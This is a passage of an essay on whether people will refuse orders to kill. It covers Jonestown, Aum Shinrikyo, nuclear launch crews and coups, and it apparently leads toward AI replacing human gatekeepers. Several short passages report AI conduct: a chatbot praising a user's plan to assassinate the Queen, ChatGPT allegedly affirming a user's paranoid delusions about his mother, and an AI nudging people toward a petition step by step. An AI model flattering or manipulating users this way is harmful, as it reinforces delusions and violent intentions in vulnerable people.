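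A machine may still get authority from the people who install it. Kahn and colleagues note that military personnel could be told under standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior officers, rather than the operator's bias, would then be responsible. Suppose the dam's owners require operators to open the sluices whenever the software says "release recommended", and discipline anyone who does not. An operator who thinks the software is wrong may comply anyway, out of obedience to the owners or fear of losing the job. The owners would have to change the rule, because showing the software's record of mistakes to an operator who already distrusts it would make no difference.

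## What cults and extremist groups show

Like the dam operator bound by the owners' rule, cult members can privately doubt what they are told to do. A leader who wants them to kill only needs to convince them that the cause matters more than their doubts. Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo both did this with some of their members. But most people who come into contact with such groups never join, and few members of any religious movement kill anyone.

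### How a group builds devotion

The best-known account comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through "thought reform", Communist China's political re-education of prisoners and students. A chapter on "ideological totalism" in his book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) lists eight features of such environments. Janja Lalich's *Thought-Reform System* (2024) summarises the first two. In "milieu control", the group controls all communication, even what members tell themselves, so that they spend no time on doubts. In "mystical manipulation", the leader claims a higher authority whose purpose justifies any means. Lifton's other six are a demand for purity, constant confession, a doctrine that nobody may question, jargon that cuts arguments short, a habit of trusting the doctrine over one's own experience, and a claim to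 decide who deserves to exist.

Lifton's list describes life inside an established group more than how people come to join one. The *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*, sworn in June 1978, describes how she joined Peoples Temple, a Californian church led by Jim Jones that she had since left. She joined at 18, hoping to help others and bring some discipline to her own life. The Temple preached social change, so it attracted people who already wanted to serve a cause. Those who disliked what they found could leave, at least in the early years, so the people who stayed were on average more committed.

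Isolation came later, in 1977, when Jones moved to Jonestown, the Temple's settlement in the jungle of Guyana, and many members followed. Blakey wrote that only the most trusted could leave, and only on assignments. Most people worked in the fields from seven in the morning until six at night, six days a week, with a shorter day on Sunday. Jones talked over the loudspeakers for about six hours a day and held long meetings six nights a week. This left members little chance to hear other opinions and little energy to form their own.

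The Temple's demands also grew over time. Members showed their loyalty by giving up possessions, sleep and food, and Blakey recalled that people saw dark circles under the eyes as a good sign. In 1977 the Temple assigned her to find a former adviser of Jones's and offer him up to $10,000 to keep quiet. It later assigned her to help intimidate him outside a courthouse. Someone who has done such things for a cause has a strong motive to keep believing in it.

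Growing commitments have the best experimental support of these steps. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17 per cent of those asked with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies usually found much smaller effects. Milgram's 15-volt increases and the AI that led people towards a petition one commitment at a time fit the same pattern.

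There is also reasonable evidence that the people around a recruit matter. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the Chinese programme, reported in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) that its central method was to put each prisoner in a small group of others whose reform was further advanced. These fellow prisoners influenced the newcomer more than the interrogators did.

The case for confession and jargon is weaker. In a talk recorded in WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, Lifton described thought reform as a sequence of emotional assault, leniency, confession and re-education. Confession could plausibly work because the group learns who has doubts and gains information it can use against them. But Lifton interviewed people who had been through every stage, so his evidence cannot show which stages mattered. His list is also a poor guide to which groups will turn violent, because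 monasteries and armies also isolate recruits, tire them out and teach them jargon, and few of them produce murderers.

### Most people walk away

Only 21 American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War, while more than 3,500 returned, although many Americans in the 1950s feared that Communist interrogators could take over a prisoner's mind. Albert Biderman, who studied the returning prisoners, told the same WNYC symposium that compliance probably depended less on moral character than on the situation, and that "No one complied completely; no one resisted completely."

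The fear returned in the 1970s, this time about new religions. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested it on the Unification Church, whose members the newspapers called Moonies. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed about 1,000 people who had attended the church's residential workshops in the London area. About 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. Fewer than one in twenty of the people exposed to the supposedly irresistible techniques therefore became lasting members.

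Professional bodies and courts also gave little support to strong theories of brainwashing. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on cults' "deceptive and indirect" persuasion because it lacked scientific rigour. In 1990, in *United States v. Fishman*, a federal court in California refused to hear expert testimony that thought reform had impaired a defendant's mind, because scientists did not generally accept the theory as applied to religious groups.

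Defenders of the theory now make more modest claims. The reference entry *Extreme Influence* defines thought reform as a programme "capable of" substantially changing behaviour and attitudes, so a programme could meet the definition and still fail most of the time. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that the theory should explain why committed members find it so hard to leave, and that it never explained well why people join. Barker's figures are weaker evidence against this version, though it still has trouble explaining why many members left within two years.

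A group that converts one visitor in twenty would probably fail to convert a gatekeeper chosen at random, but it can gain a thousand devoted members by bringing in 20,000 visitors.

### Rehearsing for death at Jonestown

On 18 November 1978, 909 people died at Jonestown, all but two from cyanide, according to the Jonestown Institute's *How many people died on November 18?* Nine more members and visitors died elsewhere in Guyana that day. Of the 918 dead, 304 were under 18, and *If you don’t love children, you don’t understand socialism* puts the number under twelve at 190. Children and teenagers made up 36 per cent of the settlement.

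Jones had prepared people for this. By Blakey's account, sirens woke the settlement at least once a week for a "white night", or state of emergency, and about fifty members with rifles went from cabin to cabin to make sure everyone turned out. The Jonestown Institute's *What are White Nights?* notes that some former members remember only two or three, partly because people use the term for different things.

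On one white night, Jones's staff told everyone, including the children, to line up and drink a red liquid, which they said would kill them within 45 minutes. Everyone drank it. When the time was up, Jones explained that there was no poison and that they had passed a loyalty test. Blakey wrote that she was too exhausted to find it traumatic and no longer cared whether she lived. Other defectors gave the same account of the test in Time's *Cult of Death*.

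The drill got people used to drinking when told to, but it also taught them to expect the drink to be harmless. Chris O'Neal, a survivor quoted in the Jonestown Institute's *The Drama of the Park Hotel*, remembered voting on who would be willing to die and said, "I thought it was just a scare." Some of those who queued in November may have expected another test. Odell Rhodes, a teacher, told the inquest that he realised the drum held real poison when a boy he was helping went into convulsions. A missile crew could likewise obey a real launch order because it suspected a drill.

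Jones also used the threat of mass suicide against outsiders. In September 1977, when a former member was trying to recover her son through the Guyanese courts, the Temple had Blakey and a colleague phone a senior official and tell him that everyone in Jonestown would die by 3.30 that afternoon unless the government stalled the case. The Temple called off the threat after hearing that the case had stalled. Mary McCormick Maaga, in *Freedom and Loyalty*, traces such threats back to 1973 and finds that they usually followed defections. She considers the departures of Blakey and another senior woman, Teri Buford, pivotal in the decision to die.

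Jones punished people just for asking to leave. Rhodes had to work longer hours because he wrote Jones a letter saying he wanted to go. Jones had guards beat another man, Tom Partak, for wanting to leave, according to Rhodes's testimony in Mohmand's *Reconstructing the Jonestown Narrative*.

### Christine Miller's objection

The last crisis began when Congressman Leo Ryan visited Jonestown to investigate, and some residents left with him. Temple gunmen followed the party to a nearby airstrip and killed Ryan and four others. Meanwhile, Jones gathered everyone else in the settlement's pavilion, where a tape recorder was running. *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*, by Howard, Whicker and colleagues, is the fullest transcript of the tape.

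Jones told the crowd that someone was about to shoot the pilot of Ryan's plane, that soldiers would then parachute in and torture the children, and that the kindest course was to take a potion and die quietly. Then he asked for dissenting opinions. Christine Miller asked whether it was too late to move to Russia, as the Temple had once planned. Jones said it was, because the killing had started. His argument had some merit, because his own followers had just made every peaceful alternative much harder.

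Miller kept arguing and proposed an airlift. She said that twenty-odd people leaving was no reason for 1,200 to die, that if they killed themselves, their enemies would win, and that everyone had a right to choose their own destiny. "I look at our babies and I think they deserve to live," she said. Jones stayed polite for most of this. He said he liked her, promised to radio the Russians, and told her that without him life had no meaning. He rebuked her only once, for telling the leader what to do.

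The crowd was much harsher. People applauded Jones's replies and shouted over Miller's. One woman asked why Miller didn't leave and told her she must be scared to die. Jim McElvane, one of Jones's close associates, said she was only alive because of Jones. Jones was raising a small boy, John, as his son, and when Miller asked whether Jones wanted to see the boy die, the meeting erupted. She complained that people became hostile when anyone disagreed. Soon afterwards she gave up, saying, "That's all I've got to say," and she died with the others.

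When two people refused to go on in Milgram's laboratory, most participants refused too. Miller argued alone against a leader the crowd loved, and everyone could see what happened to a dissenter. But she was not the only one with doubts. A woman who spoke soon afterwards said she had once felt just as Miller did, but had changed her mind because most of those who left were white. Others may have had doubts and kept quiet. The recording also stops and starts dozens of times, so it may be missing other objections.

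### Who got away

Only seven of the people alive in Jonestown when the deaths began survived, according to the Jonestown Institute's *Were there any eyewitnesses to the deaths in Jonestown?* The leadership had sent three of them away with money for the Soviet embassy. Hyacinth Thrash, an elderly woman, was in her cabin, asleep or pretending to be dead. The other three, Stanley Clayton, Odell Rhodes and Grover Davis, each decided separately not to take part.

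None of those three openly resisted. Rhodes heard the doctor ask for a stethoscope, walked off with a nurse to fetch one, and hid under a building. Clayton told the guards that he was ready to die and was going to say goodbye to some friends. One guard embraced him, and when the guard looked away, Clayton ran into the bush.

The Jonestown Institute counts 11 residents who walked out on the morning of the meeting and 16 who left with Ryan before it began, one of whom, Larry Layton, was only posing as a defector. Excluding him, 26 people left before the meeting and three slipped away from it. Some of the 26 must have had doubts for a long time, and they acted on them before leaving became even more dangerous.

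### Suicide or murder?

The children were too young to consent, so their deaths were murders whatever the adults intended. Clayton saw one nurse give a baby poison from a cup and saw another baby receive an injection. Parents and nurses were in effect the children's gatekeepers, and many of them took part in killing them.

The dispute about the adults is over how many drank the poison willingly. The sociologist John R. Hall, quoted in the Jonestown Institute's *Should the deaths in Jonestown be considered as suicides or murders?*, considers the presence of armed guards at least implicitly coercive. But he adds that the guards spoke of their own deaths in glorious terms and then took the poison too, and that nobody rushed forward to tip over the vat. The Jonestown Institute's *1978* finds no evidence that anyone forced people to drink at gunpoint.

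Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese government's pathologist, made the strongest claim of murder, saying in December 1978 that no more than 200 people had died voluntarily. The Jonestown Institute's *Was it murder or suicide?* builds on his report of needle marks on 83 of 100 bodies and concludes that 700 or more of the dead may have been murdered.

Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion whose sisters Annie and Carolyn died at Jonestown, examines Mootoo's evidence in *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo*. She accepts that the medical staff injected some people against their will. But Mootoo originally reported tests on only 64 bodies, and the number grew each time he retold his account. He may also have made some of the needle marks himself while taking samples.

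The inquest's verdict of murder is weak evidence. The jurors, who had not heard the tape, first decided that Jones had killed himself, and the magistrate shouted at them. Ten minutes later, Mohmand writes, they held Jones and persons unknown criminally responsible for almost all the deaths.

Some adults were probably eager, some resigned, some afraid of the guards and some held down, but no one can give the proportions. Even the willing had spent months in a place where Jones controlled the news, and they were choosing between poison and an invasion he had invented.

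### Aum Shinrikyo's chosen five

On 20 March 1995 five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released a nerve agent on Tokyo underground trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. One of the five, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon, and the others had studied physics or engineering. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, and more than a thousand of them had given up their families and property to live in its communes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, needed only ten people for the attack, five to release the nerve agent and five as getaway drivers.

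Hayashi later told the court that he had looked at the passengers around him, thought that they would die, and remembered that he was a doctor, but went ahead anyway. Aum had taught him an answer to such doubts. Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), explains that Asahara had adapted the Buddhist idea of *poa*, the passage of a soul to a higher state, to teach that a guru who ordered a killing could be doing the victim a favour. A believer could therefore see compassion as a reason to obey. Kenichi Hirose, another attacker, wrote from prison that intense experiences during meditation had convinced him that Asahara's teaching was true.

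Aum members who wanted to leave risked being killed. In 1989 members killed Shuji Taguchi, who had said he wanted to go. Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist, left but returned in 1994 with a patient's son to rescue the patient from an Aum facility. Members caught both men and told the son that he could go free only if he killed Ochida, which he did. A court later gave the son a suspended sentence. But Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped to murder a lawyer and the lawyer's family in 1989, fled a few months later and lived to stand trial.

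The trials could not show how many of Aum's members would have refused to attack the trains. Asahara's lieutenants presumably approached people they expected to agree, and the murders of Taguchi and Ochida were a warning to anyone else. But Hayashi's case shows that someone the leaders had picked for his loyalty could carry out the attack even though he was a doctor, knew exactly what the substance would do and pitied the victims.

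### When the prophecy fails

In their famous 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that people can become more devoted to a false belief after events disprove it. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. They reported that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and began seeking converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort of having conflicting beliefs.

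Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly opened papers to show that much of this was wrong. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. They had sent messages to flying-saucer clubs, written to editors and, according to the researchers' own notes, tried hard to persuade five visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the prediction failed. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a spaceship to collect her physically, and her many later books never mention the prediction.

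The researchers had also helped produce what they reported. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he dismissed Martin's first explanation, went outside and asked her chief follower, Charles Laughead, for help with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, replied, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world.

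Kelly has strong evidence about recruitment and the researchers' conduct, but less decisive evidence about belief. Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from space for years, and a believer could rescue the prophecy by saying she had never expected a physical spaceship. The historian Aaron Gulyas makes a similar point in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance survives the criticism. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses and a Baha'i sect, whose members became less enthusiastic or recruited less after a prediction failed.

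Followers are probably easier to disillusion than the book led students to think, at least when the leader names a date. That helps a gatekeeper only if the prediction fails before the order arrives. Jones told his followers that soldiers would arrive within minutes, and those who drank the poison died before they could see that he was wrong.

### Recent cases involving AI

Some newer cases involve people who are preoccupied with AI or talk with it. The Zizians are a loose group, many of whom have technical training. Reporters and critics named them after Jack LaSota, who blogged as "Ziz". LaSota had spent time with Californians worried about the dangers of AI, and wrote about veganism, decision theory and the claim that each mind is divided into two selves. Former associates allege that LaSota encouraged harmful experiments with sleep.

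Several violent deaths involved people linked to the group. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was stabbed to death in January 2025. He had been due to testify against former tenants whom prosecutors accused of attacking him with a sword in 2022. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with Lind's murder. Three days after Lind's death, a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut with murdering Maland, and Youngblut pleaded not guilty. The charges LaSota faced in 2025 involved trespassing, drugs and guns, but none of the killings.

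The deaths are facts, but the charges are allegations, and outsiders chose the label "cult". The charges do not establish that LaSota ordered anyone to kill. If prosecutors are right about who did what, the case suggests that people can become violent for a cause without a compound, loudspeakers or a leader who gives orders.

A chatbot can reinforce a person's belief without a group. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it called his plan wise. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that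 his homicidal thoughts came first, which would mean that the chatbot encouraged a plan it had not started.

Courts have established less about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his suspicion that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. That December her estate sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions and made her a target. It is much harder to establish whether he would have killed her without the chatbot than to show that it agreed with him, and the lawsuit's claims about its role in her death are allegations.

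Such a chatbot exerts a little of what Lifton called milieu control, because it is always available, takes the user's side, and can crowd out people who would disagree. Replika had no cause to advance and no goal of having the Queen killed, but a system with a goal could choose which people to encourage.

Serious delusions are rare among ChatGPT users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, and very few people with psychosis hurt anyone.

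### Devotees at the gate

These cases are weak evidence of how an ordinary officer or dam operator would respond to an order to kill. Recruits chose to join, most of those who disliked the group left, and historians pay far more attention to the few groups that killed than to the thousands that did not. Nobody could therefore estimate an average refusal rate from Jonestown.

The average refusal rate is the wrong figure, though, if a leader chooses the gatekeeper. Suppose that only one in 200 members of a movement of 1,000 would kill on command. A member picked at random would refuse 99.5 per cent of the time, but a leader who knows the members well can still find the five who would obey, which is as many as Aum sent onto the trains. The same holds for a government or company whose head fills the important posts with admirers. As many people as before may have to approve an action, but all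 of them would do so for the same person.

A devotee can also apply for the job. Before he went to Windsor, prosecutors said, Chail had tried to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. He failed, but a calmer applicant with the same aim might have succeeded. Selectors looking for punctual, disciplined people who follow instructions would find many of those qualities in a devotee, and one who believes the cause justifies any means will have no qualms about lying in the interview.

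## When soldiers and officers refused, and when they did not

Armed forces also look for disciplined people who follow instructions, yet some of the most famous refusals come from their ranks. In each of three nuclear cases, one officer is said to have kept a mistake from starting a war. Only one of these accounts involves an officer refusing an order to launch, and that incident may never have happened.

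### Arkhipov, Bassett and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and planes were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo. It surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board. He later described blinding searchlights, planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 cannon shells being fired.

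Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the National Security Archive (2022) that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

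Ketov was not on B-59, and other accounts differ from his. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, remembered Savitsky losing his temper while the submarine was still under water. In Orlov's recollections, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997, and said nothing about his own part in it.

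Peace News repeats the common claim that Savitsky could not fire without the consent of two other officers. If so, Arkhipov had a veto, but only the rules enforced it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet weapons did not yet have blocking devices and that crews had custody of nuclear torpedoes at sea. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov did not need a veto because he prevented a wrongful launch by telling a frightened Savitsky what was actually happening.

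The doubtful case is that of John Bordne, a former missile mechanic at the American base on Okinawa, who says that his crew received a coded order to launch its four nuclear missiles before dawn on 28 October 1962. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) reports his claim that the codes matched at all three stages of checking. According to Bordne, the launch officer, Captain William Bassett, halted the procedure because only one of the missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union and American forces were still one alert level short of war. Bordne says that Bassett also sent two armed men to stop another crew, and that the major who had issued the order then withdrew it.

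Six other airmen from the missile sites rejected the story in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. One of them said Bordne could not have known the targets. Bassett was dead, and Air Force historians found no record of the incident. The anonymous crew member Ota had relied on for confirmation told Stars and Stripes that he had been in the power room and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it half a century later. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, cautions that missing records would not disprove the story, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Still, the story rests on Bordne's word alone. Even in his account, Bassett's own refusal covered only four missiles, and it took armed men to stop the other crew.

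Stanislav Petrov's case is well documented, but he had less power than his reputation suggests. He was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre in September 1983 when its computer reported several missiles coming from the United States. Petrov resisted automation bias and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, he doubted that a real attack would start with so few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and made mistakes.

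Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch, as Podvig points out in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). The alarm had apparently already gone to the General Staff automatically. Podvig says Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order. Chatham House attaches more importance to Petrov's report, because it may have prevented the preliminary command. Podvig accepts that the report helped but thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false. Training data had set off a similar alarm in 1978, and nobody had begun the launch procedure then either.

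### Always and never

Nuclear forces do not want crews who behave like Bassett in Bordne's story. Under Feaver's always/never dilemma, a crew that holds back on a valid order has failed, just as a crew that launches without one has. Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thinks political leaders have asked military commands to do the impossible by demanding both "always" and "never".

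Codes, electronic locks and second keys can do much to prevent an unauthorized launch. Carrying out an authorized launch still depends on people turning those keys, so the Air Force selects and drills crews until compliance is routine. A crew that paused to ask whether an order was wise might prevent a catastrophe, but it would have little basis for deciding, because the message contains a code to check but no reasons for the order.

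Selection for willingness to launch can be explicit. Steve Jonak, a former trainee, told The Kirkwood Call (*They did what*, 2011) that at the start of the course recruits had to sign a form promising, "to the best of my knowledge", to launch a nuclear weapon on a valid order from the president. Anyone who would not sign went home. Just before graduation, they got a second form without that phrase. Jonak, who was two weeks from finishing first in his class, was uncomfortable enough with this form to seek out an officer.

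Major Harold Hering had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam before he began training for a missile crew. In 1973, as the Watergate scandal worsened for President Nixon, Hering asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He says in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane* that he had assumed there must be checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force took him off the course, held that he had no need to know the answer, and eventually discharged him.

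Hering had not refused anything. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes a screening programme that was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions. The Air Force had a reasonable point, because two officers underground cannot assess a president's mental health, and a force whose crews all tried to do so would be useless as a deterrent. But that means someone above the crews has to make the assessment.

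Under current American rules, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the consent of Congress or any military leader, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. If missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

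The US policy that the president alone can order a nuclear launch dates from 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). It began partly as a safeguard, because President Truman wanted to limit what his generals could do (Dumbacher, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*). It protects against a reckless general but relies entirely on the president. By contrast, Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone.

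Officers may still refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has written that military law requires them to follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. But the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Military lawyers also review the prepared war plans in advance, so an officer who objected to one would be contradicting the lawyers as well as the president.

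### How many would turn the key?

The United States measures how reliably its crews carry out launch orders but keeps the results secret. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) draws on the instruction that governs the tests, which Hayes obtained. The instruction requires each service to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit the weapon within the time limit.

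Even the secret figures could not show how many crews would refuse. They combine lost messages with crew failures, so a score of 95 per cent could mean that one message in 20 was lost and every crew acted, or that every message arrived and one crew in 20 did not act. The instruction asks for estimates of both parts, but the tests use exercise messages. Because a crew has no moral reason to refuse a launch it knows is a test, these drills measure skill and speed much better than willingness to launch.

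According to a rumour, the Air Force ran a launch drill in the 1970s without telling the crews it was a drill, and up to a third of them refused to launch. A message-board discussion, *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch*, offers no evidence for this and points out that the 1983 film *WarGames* opens with such a test.

The closest thing to a real test was an accident in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one centre obeyed and that the others recognised the order as a mistake. About 97 per cent therefore refused, and the officers did not know that anyone would count their responses. But rejecting an alert order that looks wrong is much easier than rejecting a launch order that looks right. And in a system with 30 centres, a single officer who obeys a false order may be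 enough to cause a disaster.

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty American troops whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that 69 per cent said yes when this question came first, and 56 per cent did when it followed questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

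The lab asked 750 veterans and serving personnel a similar question that month, this time allowing the answer "other". Forty-four per cent said they would comply, 42 per cent said they would refuse, and 14 per cent chose "other", according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*. Many wrote that they would ask for more information, protest or resign, and one wrote of becoming "violently ill".

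As with Hofling's nurses, people may act very differently from how they say they would. The respondents were also not missile crews, whom the Air Force has screened for willingness. The 13-point drop after a few questions about the law is more useful than either percentage, because it suggests that many respondents' answers were not settled convictions.

### Soldiers sent against their own parliaments

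A soldier facing a crowd can see both the people an order would hurt and what other soldiers are doing. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the Russian parliament building, with tens of thousands of supporters outside.

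The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August with KGB special forces, including the Alpha unit, supported by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers looked at the crowd and told their commander they would not go. Generals in the other forces made excuses not to send their troops. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but nobody attacked the building, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day.

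How much of this was refusal is disputed. Some of the plotters later denied that they had ever given a final order to attack, and once the coup had failed, everyone involved had a motive to remember refusing. Alpha had carried out such an order before. That January it helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an operation that killed more than a dozen civilians, and leaders in Moscow then denied responsibility. By August its officers knew they could be disowned for following orders, and this time they had no written order.

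The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as everyone else, because they dread fighting one another. If so, many of those who held back in Moscow may have been guessing who would win. Such refusal is fragile, because the same officers might have attacked if they had expected the others to. It can also spread from a few officers to the rest, much as most of Milgram's participants stopped obeying after two other "teachers" refused.

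Refusal achieves less when the person refusing is easy to replace. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took his troops into the city in June, when the army killed at least several hundred people. The Chinese leaders had two weeks to replace Xu, whereas the Moscow plotters needed Alpha that night.

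South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10.30 on the night of 3 December 2024. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could cancel the declaration by a majority vote. Members climbed over fences to get in while staff barricaded the doors. At about one in the morning, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law.

Investigations and trials have since documented in unusual detail who did what. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the restricted airspace over Seoul, repeatedly withheld clearance from the helicopters carrying special forces because nobody would tell him why they were flying. This delayed them by about 40 minutes, until army headquarters overrode him. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building. Cho told the troops following him to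 wait on the far side of a bridge. Some of the officers sent to seize the election commission's servers loitered at motorway services and convenience stores.

Others complied, at least in part. Special forces broke windows and entered the Assembly building, and police closed its gates to some members. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. It found that he had told commanders to drag lawmakers out, and credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced the national police chief, whose officers had closed the gates, to 12 years.

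Hardly any of the Korean officers who frustrated the plan refused openly. They asked what an order was for, waited for clarification or moved slowly. Delay is safer for an officer than open defiance, and it worked because the Assembly needed only a couple of hours. It would not have worked for a missile crew with a time limit, or against a leader who could wait until morning and appoint someone else.

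### The duty to refuse

Officers in Seoul had the law on their side, but they had to recognise that at midnight, without a judge to ask. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal rejected superior orders as a defence. The United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule in 1950 as Nuremberg Principle IV, which holds that someone who acts on orders is still responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". That condition leaves room for arguments about duress, which divided the judges in Erdemović's case.

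Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. It excuses subordinates only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the excuse can apply only to other crimes, such as some war crimes.

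The United States has not joined the court, but its own military law is similar. Service members may presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. This favours obedience when a soldier is unsure. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an order is illegal. The soldier may be court-martialled for refusing if the order turns out to be lawful, but will usually be excused for obeying if it turns out to be illegal in a way that was not obvious. The duty to refuse is therefore strongest when an order is obviously wrong, and gives little help to a gatekeeper facing a plausible order with a hidden flaw.

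In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious behaviour, "punishable by death". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank and pay. In February 2026 a federal judge found that the punishment probably violated Kelly's right to free speech and blocked it while his lawsuit continued.

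Both sides largely accepted the rule. Critics of the video objected that it named no illegal order and invited troops to doubt lawful ones. Its defenders could soon point to a case from September 2025, when American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs, then struck it again and killed two survivors. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. Officials replied that the second strike was lawful because its target was the boat. If officials and lawyers can argue for months over whether a case fits the manual's example, an operator with minutes to decide may well not find the order clearly illegal.

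The Human Security Lab found that telling troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. Public threats over this kind of reminder could weaken its effect, because troops who have seen a senator face punishment for giving similar advice may conclude that refusing is riskier than the law implies.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

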